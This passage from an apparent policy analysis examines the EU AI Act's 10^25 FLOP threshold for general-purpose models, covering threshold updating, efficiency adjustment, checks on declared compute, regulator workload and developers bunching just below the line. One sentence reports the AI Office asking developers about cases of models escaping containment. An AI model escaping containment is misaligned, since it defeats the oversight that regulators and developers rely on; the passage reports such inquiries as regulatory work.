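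A threshold meant to cover models with the same abilities over time has to fall as training methods improve. At the rate cited earlier, with efficiency doubling every nine months, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would have fallen to about 1.2 × 10^24 by December 2026. One meant to cover only frontier models has to rise with the largest training runs. At 4.6-fold growth a year, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10^26 by the same date, about 300 times the threshold based on abilities.

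Erben and colleagues favour a threshold that follows the frontier. They recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because they think the lower figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains would cover many more such models.

When the study appeared in 2025, Epoch AI's list had two models above 10^26 FLOP, well short of the target. Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027, which would exceed the target. A fixed threshold may therefore cover the intended number of models for only about a year.

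A higher threshold should also reduce bunching. Reaching 10^26 FLOP costs about $174 million at the price assumed earlier, so duties costing $1.7 million would add only 1%. Developers planning to use up to 1.14 times the threshold would stop just below it, compared with up to 1.48 times at 10^25. But every model between the two thresholds would leave the upper tier unless the Commission designated it.

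The study compares three ways to keep a threshold up to date. One is to tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and at most six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives figures would have been above it. But a leading developer could influence the threshold by revealing or concealing its largest run, and smaller developers could not plan around a number that changed whenever a rival announced a larger one.

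Regular reviews are more predictable. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold set for six months must allow for compute to double. But developers know when each review is due and can time their training runs or disclosures around it. The third option is for an expert body to assess the threshold continuously and change it when necessary, which is more responsive but gives developers less warning.

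Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year in their summary but lean towards continuous assessment in the detailed chapter. They also suggest publishing the range in which future thresholds will probably fall, so that a change doesn't surprise developers in the middle of a training run. That would be fairer to honest developers, but it would also help others plan to stay just below the threshold.

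### Adjusting for efficiency

A regulator could instead keep the threshold fixed and adjust each model's compute figure for how efficiently the model was trained. Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy used a version of this idea, called effective compute, and required new safety tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, whether through more computation or better methods.

With an efficiency adjustment, a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP using methods three times as efficient as those of 2024 would count as 1.2 × 10^25 and cross the EU line. The adjustment would remove the advantage of replacing compute with better methods. It would also penalise developers for being efficient, although the Act targets capable models regardless of how they are made.

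The difficulty is measuring efficiency. A developer can compare its own methods by training small models with and without each improvement, but a regulator would have to trust those results or repeat the experiments. Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of a dedicated budget for such experiments but warn that they are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the largest models. A developer could also dispute whether a gain measured on small models carries over to large ones. A 20% error in the efficiency factor moves a model as far relative to the threshold as a 20% error in its compute.

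### Checking declared compute

A line is only as good as the figures that developers report. A provider could declare too little compute, or fail to declare a training run at all. Erben and colleagues review several ways to detect this:

| Method | What the regulator could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates from hardware and from model design | Whether the provider's own figures agree | Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two |
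| Energy used in training | A third estimate | The data also come from the provider |
| Records from cloud companies | An upper limit on a customer's compute | A customer can use several companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Who could have trained a large model | Needs new laws or international agreements |
| A map of large computing clusters | Who owns enough chips | Needs information from outside the EU |
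| Test scores | Which models are unusually good for their declared compute | Efficient developers also stand out |
| Reports from employees | Direct evidence of false figures | Someone has to come forward |

One study recommends requiring both kinds of estimate from every provider, whereas the Commission's guidelines let providers choose one method. It also recommends investigating models whose scores look too high and protecting whistleblowers. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the study leaves open whether they need more protection.

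Most of these checks are too coarse to detect bunching. The study would treat two estimates as implausible if they differed more than tenfold, but a developer could bring a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP below 10^25 by understating it by only about a quarter. Outside checks are more useful for finding large understatements, such as a run of 10^26 FLOP reported as 9 × 10^24.

A regulator with full technical details can estimate training compute much more accurately. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The Commission can demand the number of parameters and tokens from a provider. A provider that wanted to understate its compute would then have to falsify records that many of its engineers had seen.

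A map of large clusters would have to include fairly small ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, the speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example has a tenth of that speed, so its owner would not have had to report it, but it would reach the threshold in 29 days.

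Test scores may be more useful for designating models for regulation than for catching false compute reports, because a distilled model can score unusually well for its compute even when the developer has reported that compute accurately.

### The price of discretion

Regulatory discretion makes a threshold harder to game, but using it takes staff, evidence and time. If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is on track to match Kumar and Manning's median forecast, by the end of 2026 there will be nearly two such models for each member of the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described. Looking for candidates below the threshold would add to the unit's work.

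Nobody knows how large regulators' workload will become. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above the threshold between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. They advise setting the threshold partly according to how many models regulators can examine properly, because a duty protects few people if nobody checks compliance.

So far the AI Office has prioritized the largest developers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, using questions the scientific panel helped write. The panel's first areas of work include loss of control, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological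 and nuclear risks.

These are sensible priorities for a small office, but they give developers near the threshold little reason to expect scrutiny. The European Commission also acknowledges that outside model evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. A provider contesting its designation could cite this acknowledgment to challenge the test results behind it.

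Individual decisions are slow as well. The Commission took almost eight months to bring the iPad's operating system under the Digital Markets Act, while Cursor released a successor to its Composer 2 model after about two months. The AI Act's lifecycle rule reduces this problem, because a designation should carry over to later versions from the same large pre-training run. The Commission would still have to start over for a model from a new pre-training run.

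Discretion also makes planning harder for developers that are not trying to avoid the rules. A start-up with $17 million for a training run may be unable to find another $1.7 million if the Commission designates its model after release. To make designation less likely, it might train a weaker model, test it less or limit its number of business customers. Some of the bunching would then move from the compute threshold to the criteria in Annex XIII.

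California has chosen more certainty. Under SB 53, no official can extend the law to a developer below the threshold, and only the legislature can change the definitions. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar rule for counting compute, so like SB 53 it would not clearly count the compute behind a teacher model.

### When to leave bunching alone

A regulator does not have to respond to every model just below a threshold. Extending the duties to another model is worthwhile only if the harm prevented exceeds the cost to the developer and the regulator. If compliance costs $1.7 million, the duties would have to reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by at least 0.17 percentage points to justify that cost, before counting the regulator's time.

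How much harm a developer does by staying below a threshold depends on the model. If Erben and colleagues are right that the 10^25 FLOP threshold now covers mostly older and less worrying models, a developer that cuts a training run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP does little harm by leaving the upper tier. The developer's customers get a slightly weaker model, and the AI Office loses some information but has more time for developers of far more capable models.

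Tolerating bunching is riskier when the threshold is close to the level at which models become dangerous. Halving a training run's compute raises predicted loss by less than 1%, so a model just below such a threshold would be nearly as dangerous as one just above it. Lawmakers can set the threshold lower than the level that worries them. If they are concerned about models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and expect developers to cut their runs by up to a third, a threshold of 10^25 would still cover any model whose developer wasn't willing to go below 1.5 × 10^25.

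That margin does not help with developers that keep a model's abilities while lowering its counted compute. A distilled student model at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP may be more capable than an ordinary model at 9.9 × 10^24, even though it is much further below the threshold. A regulator with time to examine only one of them should choose the student.
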